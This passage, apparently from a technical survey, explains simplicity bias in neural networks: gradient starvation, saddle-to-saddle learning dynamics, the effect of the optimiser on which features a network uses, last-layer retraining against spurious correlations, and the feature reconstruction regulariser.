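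Colour also predicts some labels wrongly in the Coloured MNIST training data, and these errors keep the gradient from reaching zero. If a simple feature predicts every label correctly and alone gives every training example the preferred score of 1.6, the gradient is zero for every feature, and the penalty does not push the network to learn a second one. The slab data with a perfect linear coordinate come close to this case.

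### Strong directions before weak ones

Starvation depends on the network learning the simple feature before the others. In deep networks, even a modest difference in strength can give that feature a large lead. This is clearest in deep linear networks, which stack several layers without a ReLU or other nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but because its layers multiply each other, it learns features at uneven rates.

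In a simple two-layer model, training should bring the product of a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b to a target s, the strength of some pattern in the data. With squared error, gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(s − ab) and b in proportion to a(s − ab). If both weights start out tiny, these changes are tiny too, so the product grows slowly at first and then very quickly. It grows faster when s is larger. If two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and both products start at 0.001, the weaker pattern's product has reached only 1.4% of its target when the stronger pattern's product is halfway to its own. In a single-layer model, both would get halfway at the same time.

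Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out these dynamics in 2014. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) restates the result for a two-layer network starting from small weights. Such a network learns the patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest, so the loss falls in steps. Before learning each new pattern, the network must escape a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Each escape takes time proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the pattern.

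The number of patterns learned so far is the rank of the function the network computes, so "simple" here means low rank. Nonlinear networks show signs of learning in similar stages. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* found that a linear classifier can account for a network's gains early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) connects the first escape from a saddle to a low-rank bias in ReLU networks, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham argued at ICLR 2026 that saddle-to-saddle dynamics explain a simplicity bias across architectures. Dragutinović and colleagues show that in simplified transformers with linear attention, gradient descent learns the attention heads (the parallel units that move information between positions)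 one by one.

Learning in stages explains only why a network learns weak patterns later. A deep linear network trained with squared error still learns them if training continues long enough, because learning the strong patterns doesn't reduce the error that the weak ones could remove. But when two features, such as colour and shape, predict the same label, learning one reduces the error that the other could remove. If the network learns colour first, very little cross-entropy loss remains for shape to reduce, and the delay can become practically permanent.

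### A maximum margin that uses one feature

These arguments concern only what a network learns first. They don't show whether a network trained forever would use every feature, as the maximum-margin classifier did in the earlier example with colour and shape on separate axes. Morwani and colleagues prove that for a large class of datasets it would not, because the maximum-margin network itself depends on only one feature.

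They begin by defining simplicity bias without reference to a list of features. Take a trained network and a small set of directions in input space, and split each input into the part that lies along those directions and the remainder. The network is biased in their sense if two things are true:

- Swapping the remainder of one input for that of another leaves the output almost unchanged.
- A separate network trained only on the remainders achieves high accuracy.

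The first condition means that the network does not use the remainder, and the second that the remainder contains something useful. Together they give a form of the randomisation test that applies to any dataset. Morwani and colleagues report that networks trained on photographs, including a standard set of water birds and land birds, meet the definition.

Their theorem assumes that the input coordinates are independent once the label is known. Only one coordinate, the linear one, separates the classes with a straight cut. Any number of the others, but at least one, can separate them perfectly with a more complicated boundary. The network has one hidden layer of unlimited width, and its initial weights put it in the rich regime, where the hidden units' weights change a lot during training and so learn features, unlike in the lazy regime. If training with cross-entropy converges, the final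 network depends only on the linear coordinate, with half of its hidden units responding to positive values of that coordinate and half to negative values.

Shah and colleagues described simplicity bias as sacrificing margin, because a boundary that also used the slab would lie further from the data. Their result is compatible with that of Morwani and colleagues because the two papers measure margin differently. Shah and colleagues use distance in input space. Morwani and colleagues build on a theorem by Chizat and Bach, where margin is the lowest score that any training example gets when the total size of the weights is fixed, and fitting a slab uses a lot of that total.

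Suppose two positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number is the linear coordinate and the second is the slab coordinate. A hidden unit's weight vector, including its constant offset, has length 1. If the unit divides its weight equally between the linear coordinate and the offset, it outputs 1.41 on both examples. If it gives equal positive weight to both coordinates and the offset, it outputs 1.73 on the upper example but only 0.58 on the lower one. A mirror-image unit does the reverse, but the two units average only 1.15 on each example, so putting weight on the slab coordinate lowers the scores.

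This is the strongest of the theoretical results, because neither longer training nor a larger network would change the outcome. But it holds only when the linear coordinate's margin is at least as large as the spacing of the slab bands. Shah and colleagues state that their result holds even when the linear margin is much smaller than the slab's, so the two theorems apply to different cases. This theorem also assumes that features are independent given the label, which is rarely true in photographs. Like Shah and colleagues' theorem, it compares a linear feature with nonlinear ones and doesn't rank the nonlinear ones against each other.

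### Architecture or optimiser?

In all of these mechanisms, the bias comes from gradient descent. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights are already strongly biased towards simple functions. If most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any method of finding one would give a simple function. The related volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, those that generalise well occupy far more volume in weight space than those that don't.

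Earlier tests of the volume hypothesis gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit its training data, and these networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with methods from physics and found that typical solutions often generalised as well as SGD's. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so they studied training sets of sizes in between.

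Random draws almost never fit 600 images, so they needed an indirect way to count. They used small image networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. Their algorithm wanders through the possible weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and it steers away from accuracy levels that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed at each level reveals how many settings have that accuracy. Some runs took three weeks. The peak of the resulting distribution is the test accuracy that a randomly chosen perfect fit would most likely have, and they compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradients. These are the results for their basic network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each with ten classes:

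| Training examples | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient training | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Both sides get some support. A random network that fits 600 digits is right about 75% of the time on new ones, when guessing would give 10%, and no optimiser deserves credit for that. But gradient training did better in every comparison. Its lead over the three architectures and two datasets was 21 to 30 points with 30 examples and 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. (The amount of data may also change which features a network uses, since Marty and colleagues predict a shift towards complex features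 as it grows.)

However, the experiment measured generalisation and did not give the network a choice between simple and complex features. It also used two-valued weights, and the gradient training relied on Adam. A more direct test of whether the optimiser affects the choice of feature is to change only the optimiser and keep the network and data fixed.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on a blurred version of the data from Shah and colleagues' theorem. The negative examples form one cluster on the left, and the positive ones form two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary is bent because it has to wrap around the negative cluster. In a network with 100 hidden units, gradient descent turned every unit towards the horizontal axis and produced a straight boundary. With Adam, the units settled into three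 directions, one for each cluster, and the boundary was bent.

Adam behaves differently because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Without the averaging over past steps, only the gradient's sign is left, so a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, the gradient pushed the slab weights in a consistent direction, but far too weakly. With sign-based steps, that weak gradient would move them as far as a strong one.

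Vasudeva and colleagues prove both outcomes assuming unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a loss that is linear in the score. With this loss, every example keeps its full weight however well the network classifies it, so gradient starvation cannot occur. Gradient descent still learns the straight boundary, so the differences between the gradients are enough to produce the bias without starvation. The proof for Adam leaves out its momentum.

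They also report that Adam did better than SGD on six benchmarks with spurious features. This is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' finding that Adam made no noticeable difference on the slab data, or with the crescents, where Adam didn't restore the curved boundary. The choice of metric may explain part of the discrepancy. On MNIST-CIFAR, Adam's advantage is in "decoded" accuracy, which usually means the accuracy a newly trained output layer can reach using the learned features. Adam might therefore help a network represent vehicles without making its predictions depend on them. The gap in complexity probably matters too, because a 3-slab is much closer to a linear feature than a 7-slab is.

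Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further than Adam. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix, splits the proposed update into independent directions, and makes them all the same size. In a deep linear network, an idealised version of Muon learns strong and weak patterns together at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first, without the staircase or the preference for low rank.

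Dragutinović and colleagues tested how the optimizer affects which features a network learns by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that depends on the label. They trained a convolutional network on these images, then showed it digits with a pixel that indicated the wrong label. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer and still followed it more often than the pixel at the end of training, while networks trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. When the pixel was made brighter, Muon did better than SGD, because SGD concentrated on the pixel while Muon learned both features. SGD's earlier advantage, though, was in peak accuracy on digits alone, and identifying that peak during training requires images without the pixel.

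By most definitions the pixel is the simpler feature. A network can get the label from it with one weight per class, while recognising a handwritten digit takes a lot of computation. SGD still favoured the digit when the pixel was faint. Gradient descent here favours strong features, meaning those that account for more of the input's variation, and a strong feature need not be simple. Strength and simplicity may usually go together in natural images. The colour of a swan, for example, covers a large area and is also easy to compute.

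A second experiment showed that equal treatment can hurt generalisation. The network connected seven input sources to seven output destinations through one shared layer, and it had to learn the same mapping of four items for every pairing of source and destination. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD learned the common mapping, with a shared layer of rank about four, and got the other 35 pairings right. Idealised Muon fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest, because it had memorised each training pairing separately.

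Architecture alone can't explain these results, because the same networks relied on different features when the optimiser changed, and the optimiser alone can't explain why randomly chosen networks do so well on new digits. Several of the simple functions common among random networks may fit the training data, including one that uses colour and another that uses shape. The optimiser can then determine which one the network learns, through the relative sizes of the gradients. But when one feature is far simpler than the rest, switching to Adam may not change the outcome.

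## Complex features that are learned but outweighed

The randomisation test did not show whether the networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR had learned anything about vehicles that the head then ignored. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for such neglected features and found them in most of the cases they examined, though MNIST-CIFAR was a partial exception.

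### Birds without backgrounds

The first test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell water birds from land birds. In the usual training set, only 240 of the 4,795 images show a water bird on land or a land bird on water. Bird type and background type together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any of them.

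Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the data. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, backgrounds removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
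| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row trained on no mismatched images and classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly. With the backgrounds removed, it did almost as well as the network trained on birds alone. Its weights were the same in both tests, so it could already recognise the birds, but the background features outweighed the bird features. Similarly, the toy head with weight 3 on colour and weight 1 on shape would recognise a polar bear if colour were set to zero.

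This account of features adding up in the head closely fits Waterbirds, where the logit for a whole image is roughly the logit for the bird alone plus the logit for the background alone.

Waterbirds is less clearly related to simplicity. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading clue. When bird and background always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% with the birds removed. With a perfect match, training is the same for the original and reversed tasks, which differ only in which answer counts as correct on a mismatched test image. The network does badly on both tasks, so neither feature consistently determines its predictions, whereas in the slab experiments one feature determined them all.

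### Retraining the head on balanced data

If the backbone already represents the birds, a new head should be enough to fix the predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting. They train the whole network in the standard way, then discard the head and freeze the backbone. They use the backbone to compute features for a smaller dataset in which every group has the same number of images, and fit a new linear head to these features by logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy loss. The background carries no information about the label in the balanced data, so giving it weight does not improve the new head's predictions.

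This works better when the balanced data consists of images that the backbone did not train on. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with held-out images and 80.7% with a balanced selection from the training set. The method also rescales every learned feature to the same spread, averages the heads trained on ten random balanced subsets, and penalises the sum of the absolute weights (an ℓ1 penalty), which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

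The benchmarks include two text datasets as well as Waterbirds and CelebA. In MultiNLI, a network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard head | Worst group, retrained head | Average, standard head | Average, retrained head |
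|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell on every dataset, as expected, since a spurious feature helps on data distributed like the training data. The worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the entire network to do well on its worst group. Group DRO scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four datasets. If training the whole network for this purpose does no better than replacing the head, the backbone from standard training was probably not what limited worst-group accuracy.

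The networks can't have learned about birds from the small balanced set alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

However, much of the network's knowledge about birds came from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs on which the backbone was trained before Waterbirds. A new head reached 88.7% on a backbone trained only on ImageNet, and 53.9% on one trained only on Waterbirds from random starting weights. So the 94% in the earlier table shows that standard training on Waterbirds didn't erase what the network already knew about birds, but it doesn't show that the network learned about them from images in which the background predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gap between 88.7% and 53.9% to the small size of Waterbirds. CelebA is much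 larger, and a new head reached 85.0% on a backbone trained on it from scratch, so that result is better evidence that standard training learns neglected features.

A new head can also only partly change some preferences. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the head on ImageNet images with the texture information removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Most of the preference for texture here seems to lie in the backbone, or at least in a form that a linear head can't correct.

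Someone also has to know what the spurious feature is and find enough images where it predicts the wrong label. For the swans and bears, that means collecting black swans and polar bears, and one could argue that doing so largely solves the problem by hand. Addepalli and colleagues want a method that needs only the original training data.

### Decoding the other half of the image

To study features that clearly differ in complexity, Kirichenko and colleagues returned to stacked images. The top half always shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third, which is MNIST-CIFAR. The bottom half always matches the label, and the top half matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, so pretraining on ImageNet can't have helped.

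With a 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Whenever the two halves of an image indicated different classes, the network predicted the class indicated by the top digit, as Shah and colleagues had found.

Blacking out the top half, a test similar to the one with grey backgrounds, may not show whether the network can recognise the bottom half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat a blank as a 1 and still ignore the bottom half. The team therefore used head retraining, fitting a new head on images in which every combination of top and bottom was equally common. They took its worst-group accuracy on fresh images as the decoded accuracy.

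At correlations of 95% and 99%, decoded accuracy was high on all three datasets and almost matched that of networks trained on the bottom half alone. At 100%, it was still high for the 7s and 9s and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a new head can recover the complex feature if the simple one is less than perfectly correlated with the label, or if the gap in complexity is narrower than in MNIST-CIFAR.

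One of their control experiments suggests a stricter reading. They trained a backbone on the top digits alone, so its training did not require any information about the bottom half, and then fitted a new head on the balanced stacked images. This head reached 92.5% accuracy on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the cars and trucks. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, and filters that distinguish a 0 from a 1 evidently also work well for distinguishing a coat from a dress.

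At a perfect correlation, the 7s and 9s had a decoded accuracy of 99%, clearly beating this control, a backbone trained only on digits. Clothes and vehicles did no better than the control, so the high decoded accuracy for clothes doesn't show that the network learned anything about them. At correlations of 95% and 99%, all three datasets beat the control.

The most important difference is between a perfect correlation and one that is almost perfect. Gradient starvation probably explains why, since even a few training images where the digit predicts the wrong label keep the gradient from vanishing. In MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues combined a perfect correlation with a very wide gap in complexity, and there is the least evidence that the backbone learned the complex feature under this combination.

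The decline is more gradual on coloured digits. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to sort digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour.

| Share of training digits with the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, standard head | Worst-group accuracy, retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
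| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits with random colours scored 94.5%. So even with the strongest correlations, the backbone keeps most, but not all, of what a head needs to recognise the digits. Without a control like the one for the stacked images, we can't tell how much of the 77.3% comes from training.

Kirichenko and colleagues note that Rosenfeld and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They studied domain generalisation, where the test data come from a source that is missing from the training data. When they trained a new head on data from the test source, it did well, so they concluded that standard training had already produced good enough features. They called training the head this way "cheating", because nobody has data from the test source in advance, and used the result only to motivate a different method.

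### Features that training suppresses

Decoding accuracy means little until we compare it with the accuracy from an untrained network, because features can be decodable before any training. For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of large letters built out of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier using the output of the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

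Hermann and Lampinen made this comparison for images in which shape, texture and colour could each vary. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, a classifier could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less well. Training can even weaken the neglected feature. At two of the three layers they examined in AlexNet, shape was harder to read than before training, and the same happened to texture at one layer when shape and texture both predicted the label.

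The network preferred colour to shape and shape to texture, which matched how easily each feature could be read from it before training. A ResNet-50 showed the same order. In some experiments, an easy feature even suppressed a harder but more reliable one.

These results are compatible with those on Waterbirds and CelebA. "Suppressed" here means harder to decode, and the neglected features could usually still be decoded well above chance. The experiments with redundant features also used a perfect correlation, the condition under which the evidence from the stacked images was weakest.

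Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to reconcile the two sets of findings with a theorem. In their model, each input contains a core feature and a spurious one, and each feature sometimes indicates the wrong label. In their example, the core feature is wrong 25% of the time, and the spurious one is wrong 10% of the time in one half of the training data and 20% in the other. They prove that gradient descent on the average loss learns both features, and that the spurious one gains more at every step because it agrees with the label more often. A network's predictions can therefore match the spurious feature even when the network has also learned the core one.

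This explains well why head retraining works when neither feature predicts the label perfectly. It explains less about simplicity bias, because the two features are equally simple in the model and differ only in how well they predict the label. The main version of the theorem also assumes a linear network, which couldn't learn a slab.

### A larger share for simple features

A network can learn a feature that still takes up little of its representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this by training networks on strings of 32 bits. One output had to give the value of a single bit, and another had to give whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. Because each feature had its own output, the networks had to learn both, and they reached perfect test accuracy on each.

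The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the penultimate layer each feature accounted for. If z(x) is the value of an input feature and f(x) is the list of learned features, with its average subtracted, they fitted the best linear prediction of f(x) from z(x) and computed

R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x)‖² / E‖f(x)‖²,

where E is an average over test inputs and W here holds the coefficients of the fit. An R² of 0.5 would mean that knowing the feature's value accounts for half of the variation.

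The single bit accounted for far more of the variation in the learned features than the odd-or-even feature did. When the researchers plotted the two directions in which the learned features varied most, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the single bit. The bit's share of the variation kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the harder odd-or-even feature.

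This happens partly because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to come from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. A network can build an odd-or-even test from various intermediate patterns, and the measure doesn't credit the variation in those patterns to the final answer. The gap vanished only when Lampinen and colleagues both counted every pattern of the four relevant bits and trained the hard feature first. *Representation biases* (2025) restates these findings and cites work by Fel and others that observed similar biases in larger models with more natural data.

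An unequal share of the penultimate layer does no harm in this experiment because the two features have separate outputs. But if both features predict the same label, the head tends to rely more on the one that takes up more of the layer, for the same reason that strong features leave weak ones with little gradient.

### The feature replication hypothesis

Addepalli and colleagues propose the feature replication hypothesis, which says that a network learns many copies of a simple feature and few of a complex one, and that this biases the head towards the simple feature. They illustrate this with hypothetical numbers for a ResNet, in which 462 of the 512 learned features capture colour and the other 50 capture shape. Their actual measurement comes from a much smaller network.

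For that test, they trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell handwritten 1s from 5s. In the training images, the 1s were reddish and the 5s greenish. They counted a learned feature as a colour feature if its correlation with the input's colour was above 90%, and as a shape feature if its correlation with the digit was above 90%. Of the 32 learned features, 26 were colour features, four were shape features and two were neither. On test images with random colours, the colour features had an average correlation of 0.81 with the network's output, and the shape features 0.61. The network scored 99.9% on data like the training data and 59.1% on the randomly coloured digits.

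Colour was a very good predictor of the label, although Addepalli and colleagues call the correlation weak and stress that the network learned more colour features anyway. The images of 1s had red values between 115 and 256 and green values between 0 and 141, and these ranges were swapped for the 5s. A colour is ambiguous only if both values lie between 115 and 141. If the values are independent and evenly spread, that happens in about 3.4% of images, so a network that used only colour would be right about 98% of the time. The experiment therefore shows a network replicating a simple feature that is almost as predictive as the complex one.

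The test also covers only one small network, two digits and one simple feature. The 90% threshold leaves out any learned feature that mixes colour with shape, and a different threshold could give different counts. A complex feature might also be spread over many activations, none of which tracks it closely. Counting single activations would then understate how much the network has learned about it. Lampinen and colleagues' results on nonlinear features make this plausible.

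There is some theoretical support for the idea that networks make copies. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. At first, every score is close to zero, so every example has the same influence, and the hidden units barely affect one another. How fast a unit grows depends only on the direction v of its weights, through the function

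G(v) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ max(v·xᵢ, 0),

where the sum runs over the n training examples (the proof uses a slightly smoothed version of the ReLU). G measures how well the unit's output agrees with the labels. Units turn towards the directions where G is most extreme and grow exponentially at a rate set by its size there. If one group of units grows at twice the rate of another, then by the time the faster units are a thousand times larger, the slower ones have grown only about 32-fold.

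Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the units that matter end up clustered around a few directions, which depend on the data but not on the number of units. A wider network therefore has more units pointing in each direction, but no new directions. In a network with one hidden layer, these units are the learned features, so this looks a lot like replication.

But the theorem doesn't show that simple features get more copies than complex ones. The surviving directions are those tied for the largest value of |G|, and any feature that needs other directions has negligible units early in training. A neglected feature would then be nearly absent, whereas under the replication hypothesis it is present but has fewer copies. The theorem also covers shallow networks with tiny initial weights, while Addepalli and colleagues' convolutional network was deeper and had larger initial weights.

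### Why copies tilt the head

Whatever makes the copies, their effect on a maximum-margin head follows from a short calculation by Addepalli and colleagues. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input have two features,

x = [y + n₁, y + n₂],

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Either feature predicts the label perfectly, because the noise is too small to change its sign. The features are also equally simple, so any difference in how the head treats them must come from the copying.

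For the maximum-margin classifier, the hardest positive example is (0.5, 0.5). It must score at least 1, so (w₁ + w₂)/2 ≥ 1, or w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2. The shortest weight vector that satisfies this is (1, 1), which also meets the margin condition for every other example, so without copies the head uses both features equally.

Now suppose the backbone produces d copies of the first feature and one of the second, so that the head receives [x₁, …, x₁, x₂]. The hardest example is 0.5 in every position, and the d + 1 weights must again add up to at least 2. The shortest vector divides the total equally, so each weight is 2/(d + 1). Adding up the copies gives a score of

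(2d/(d + 1)) x₁ + (2/(d + 1)) x₂,

and x₁ outweighs x₂ by d to 1.

The copies have this effect because the length of the weight vector depends on the squares of the weights. Putting a total weight of 1 on a single learned feature adds 1² = 1 to the squared length, but spreading it over five copies adds only 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5. A feature with more copies can therefore have the same influence with a shorter weight vector.

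With d = 5, every weight is 1/3 and the head still classifies all the training data correctly. Suppose that x₁ loses its connection to the label in new data, so that its mean becomes 0 and only the noise n₁ is left. The head then classifies a positive example correctly if 5n₁ + 1 + n₂ > 0, or equivalently n₁ > −(1 + n₂)/5. For a given n₂, this has probability ½ + (1 + n₂)/5. Since n₂ averages zero, overall accuracy is ½ + 1/5, or 70%. With equal weights on the two original features, the condition would be n₁ + n₂ > −1, which holds with probability 1, so accuracy would be 100%.

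With d copies, where d is at least three, accuracy is ½ + 1/d. It is 60% with ten copies and 52% with fifty, barely better than guessing, even though x₂ still predicts every label. Addepalli and colleagues prove that their regulariser restores the equal weights on this data.

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly, but the d copies outweigh the single feature long before then. Every learned feature in this example has the same average correlation with the label, so if all the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on the full distribution gives every feature the same weight. After that step, the d copies together outweigh the single feature by d to 1.

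The same calculation links replication to the share of variation that Lampinen and colleagues measured. For a maximum-margin head, d copies of a feature are equivalent to one copy that is √d times as large. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, colour was three times as strong as shape and contributed nine times as much to the score, just as nine copies with the same strength as shape would. Rescaling every learned feature to the same spread would undo a difference in size but leave the nine copies in place.

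The Coloured MNIST network relied more on colour than on shape, as this theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. With 26 colour features, four shape features and equal weights on all of them, colour should outweigh shape by 6.5 to 1. If colour and shape vary independently and by the same amount in the test images, the output's correlation should be about 0.99 with colour and 0.15 with shape. Addepalli and colleagues measured 0.81 and 0.61. Shape may have more influence than predicted because the learned features differ in size or because the head is still far from its limit.

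The slab and MNIST-CIFAR results differ from the theory in the opposite direction. With five copies of colour to one of shape, shuffling shape would lower the score of a white swan by a third in about half the cases. But when Shah and colleagues shuffled every complex feature at once, the logits barely changed. Replication could produce that result only if it were so extreme that the complex feature had almost no influence on the score. The backbone had probably hardly learned the feature, which would also explain why a new head could recover so little about the cars and trucks when the digits were perfectly predictive.

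## Training the output layer so that features can be rebuilt from the logits

If a backbone has learned the complex feature, but many copies of a simple one outweigh it, a new head should be able to reweight the features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such a head on data in which the simple feature no longer predicted the label, but this required collecting those data. Addepalli and colleagues keep the original training data and change the head's training objective.

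### The penalty

Their feature reconstruction regulariser (FRR) adds an auxiliary map, the decoder, which takes the logits and rebuilds the learned features from them as well as it can. The penalty for an input x is the size of the decoder's error,

L_FRR(x) = ‖f(x) − T(Wᵀf(x))‖,

where f(x) is the list of m learned features, W holds the head's weights and T is the decoder. In the simplest version T is linear. It multiplies the logits by a table of numbers φ, with one row per learned feature and one column per class. With 512 learned features and ten classes, the head turns 512 numbers into ten, and the decoder turns the ten back into 512. Gradient descent adjusts W and φ together. The decoder plays no part in classification, so it can be thrown away after training. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of summarising a list of errors in one number.

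An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Ordinarily, those numbers only have to help with rebuilding. Here they are the logits, so they also have to classify the input.

This should make the head use more features. Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label but also vary within each class, so that some swans are greyer than others and some have shorter necks. If the head uses only colour, the logits indicate that the animal is probably a swan and how white it is, but not whether its neck is long or short for such a swan. The best a decoder can do is output the average neck length for swans of that whiteness, which is wrong for most of them. The error shrinks only if the head changes so that the logits also depend on shape, because even a better decoder can't recover information the logits don't contain.

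Extra copies of colour, however, don't require the logits to carry any more information, because a decoder that can rebuild one copy can rebuild all of them.

Netrapalli, one of the paper's authors, describes the regulariser in the slides *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts* as ensuring that the logits contain information about all the features. The slides also list the condition that the core and spurious features must vary somewhat independently within a class. If every swan were equally white and had exactly the same neck, the class alone would determine both features, and a head that used only colour would leave no reconstruction error for the regulariser to correct.

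### What "invertible" means here

The title of the 2022 paper refers to "an invertible output mapping". In the strict sense, a map is invertible if its input can always be recovered from its output, which is impossible for a linear head with fewer logits than learned features. With 512 learned features and ten logits, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Two feature lists that differ only along those directions produce the same logits, so no decoder can distinguish them from the logits alone.

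Addepalli and colleagues therefore claim invertibility only for "the domain of features seen during training". This is a much weaker requirement, because the lists that occur in the data may fill only a small part of the 512-dimensional space. For example, five copies of colour always have the same value, so it doesn't matter that the decoder couldn't rebuild a list in which they differ. If all the lists that occur lay in a ten-dimensional subspace, a head with ten logits could be exactly invertible on them. If they vary in more than ten independent ways, a linear head and a linear decoder can't rebuild them all exactly, and training can only reduce the error. Addepalli and colleagues dropped "invertible" from the title when they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2023, and the new title, *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, is more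 accurate.

A network can also be made strictly invertible by giving it as many outputs as inputs and using only layers that can be undone, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) examined networks of this kind, using some outputs as logits and treating the rest as nuisance variables. The full output preserves everything about the input, but cross-entropy training only works to increase the information about the label in the logits. A second classifier, applied to the nuisance variables, could find task-relevant information that the logits lacked. Such a network can preserve all the information about an animal's shape and still classify the animal by colour. The paper's remedy is a modified loss that uses the second classifier during training to move information about the label into the logits.

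FRR differs in that it requires recovery from the logits alone. It also requires recovering less, only the list of learned features rather than the image.

### Three stages of training

The method begins with standard training of the whole network, using cross-entropy, to give the backbone features that are relevant to the task.

In the second stage, which Addepalli and colleagues call FRR-L (L for linear), the backbone is frozen. The head and the decoder are trained together to solve

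min over W and φ of L_CE(W, θ) + λ_L · L_FRR(θ, W, φ),

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, θ stands for the backbone's weights, both losses are averages over the training data, and λ_L sets the strength of the penalty. For their experiments on DomainBed, a benchmark for distribution shift, Addepalli and colleagues ran this stage for 3,000 or 5,000 steps, depending on the dataset, and searched for penalty strengths between a millionth and 1.

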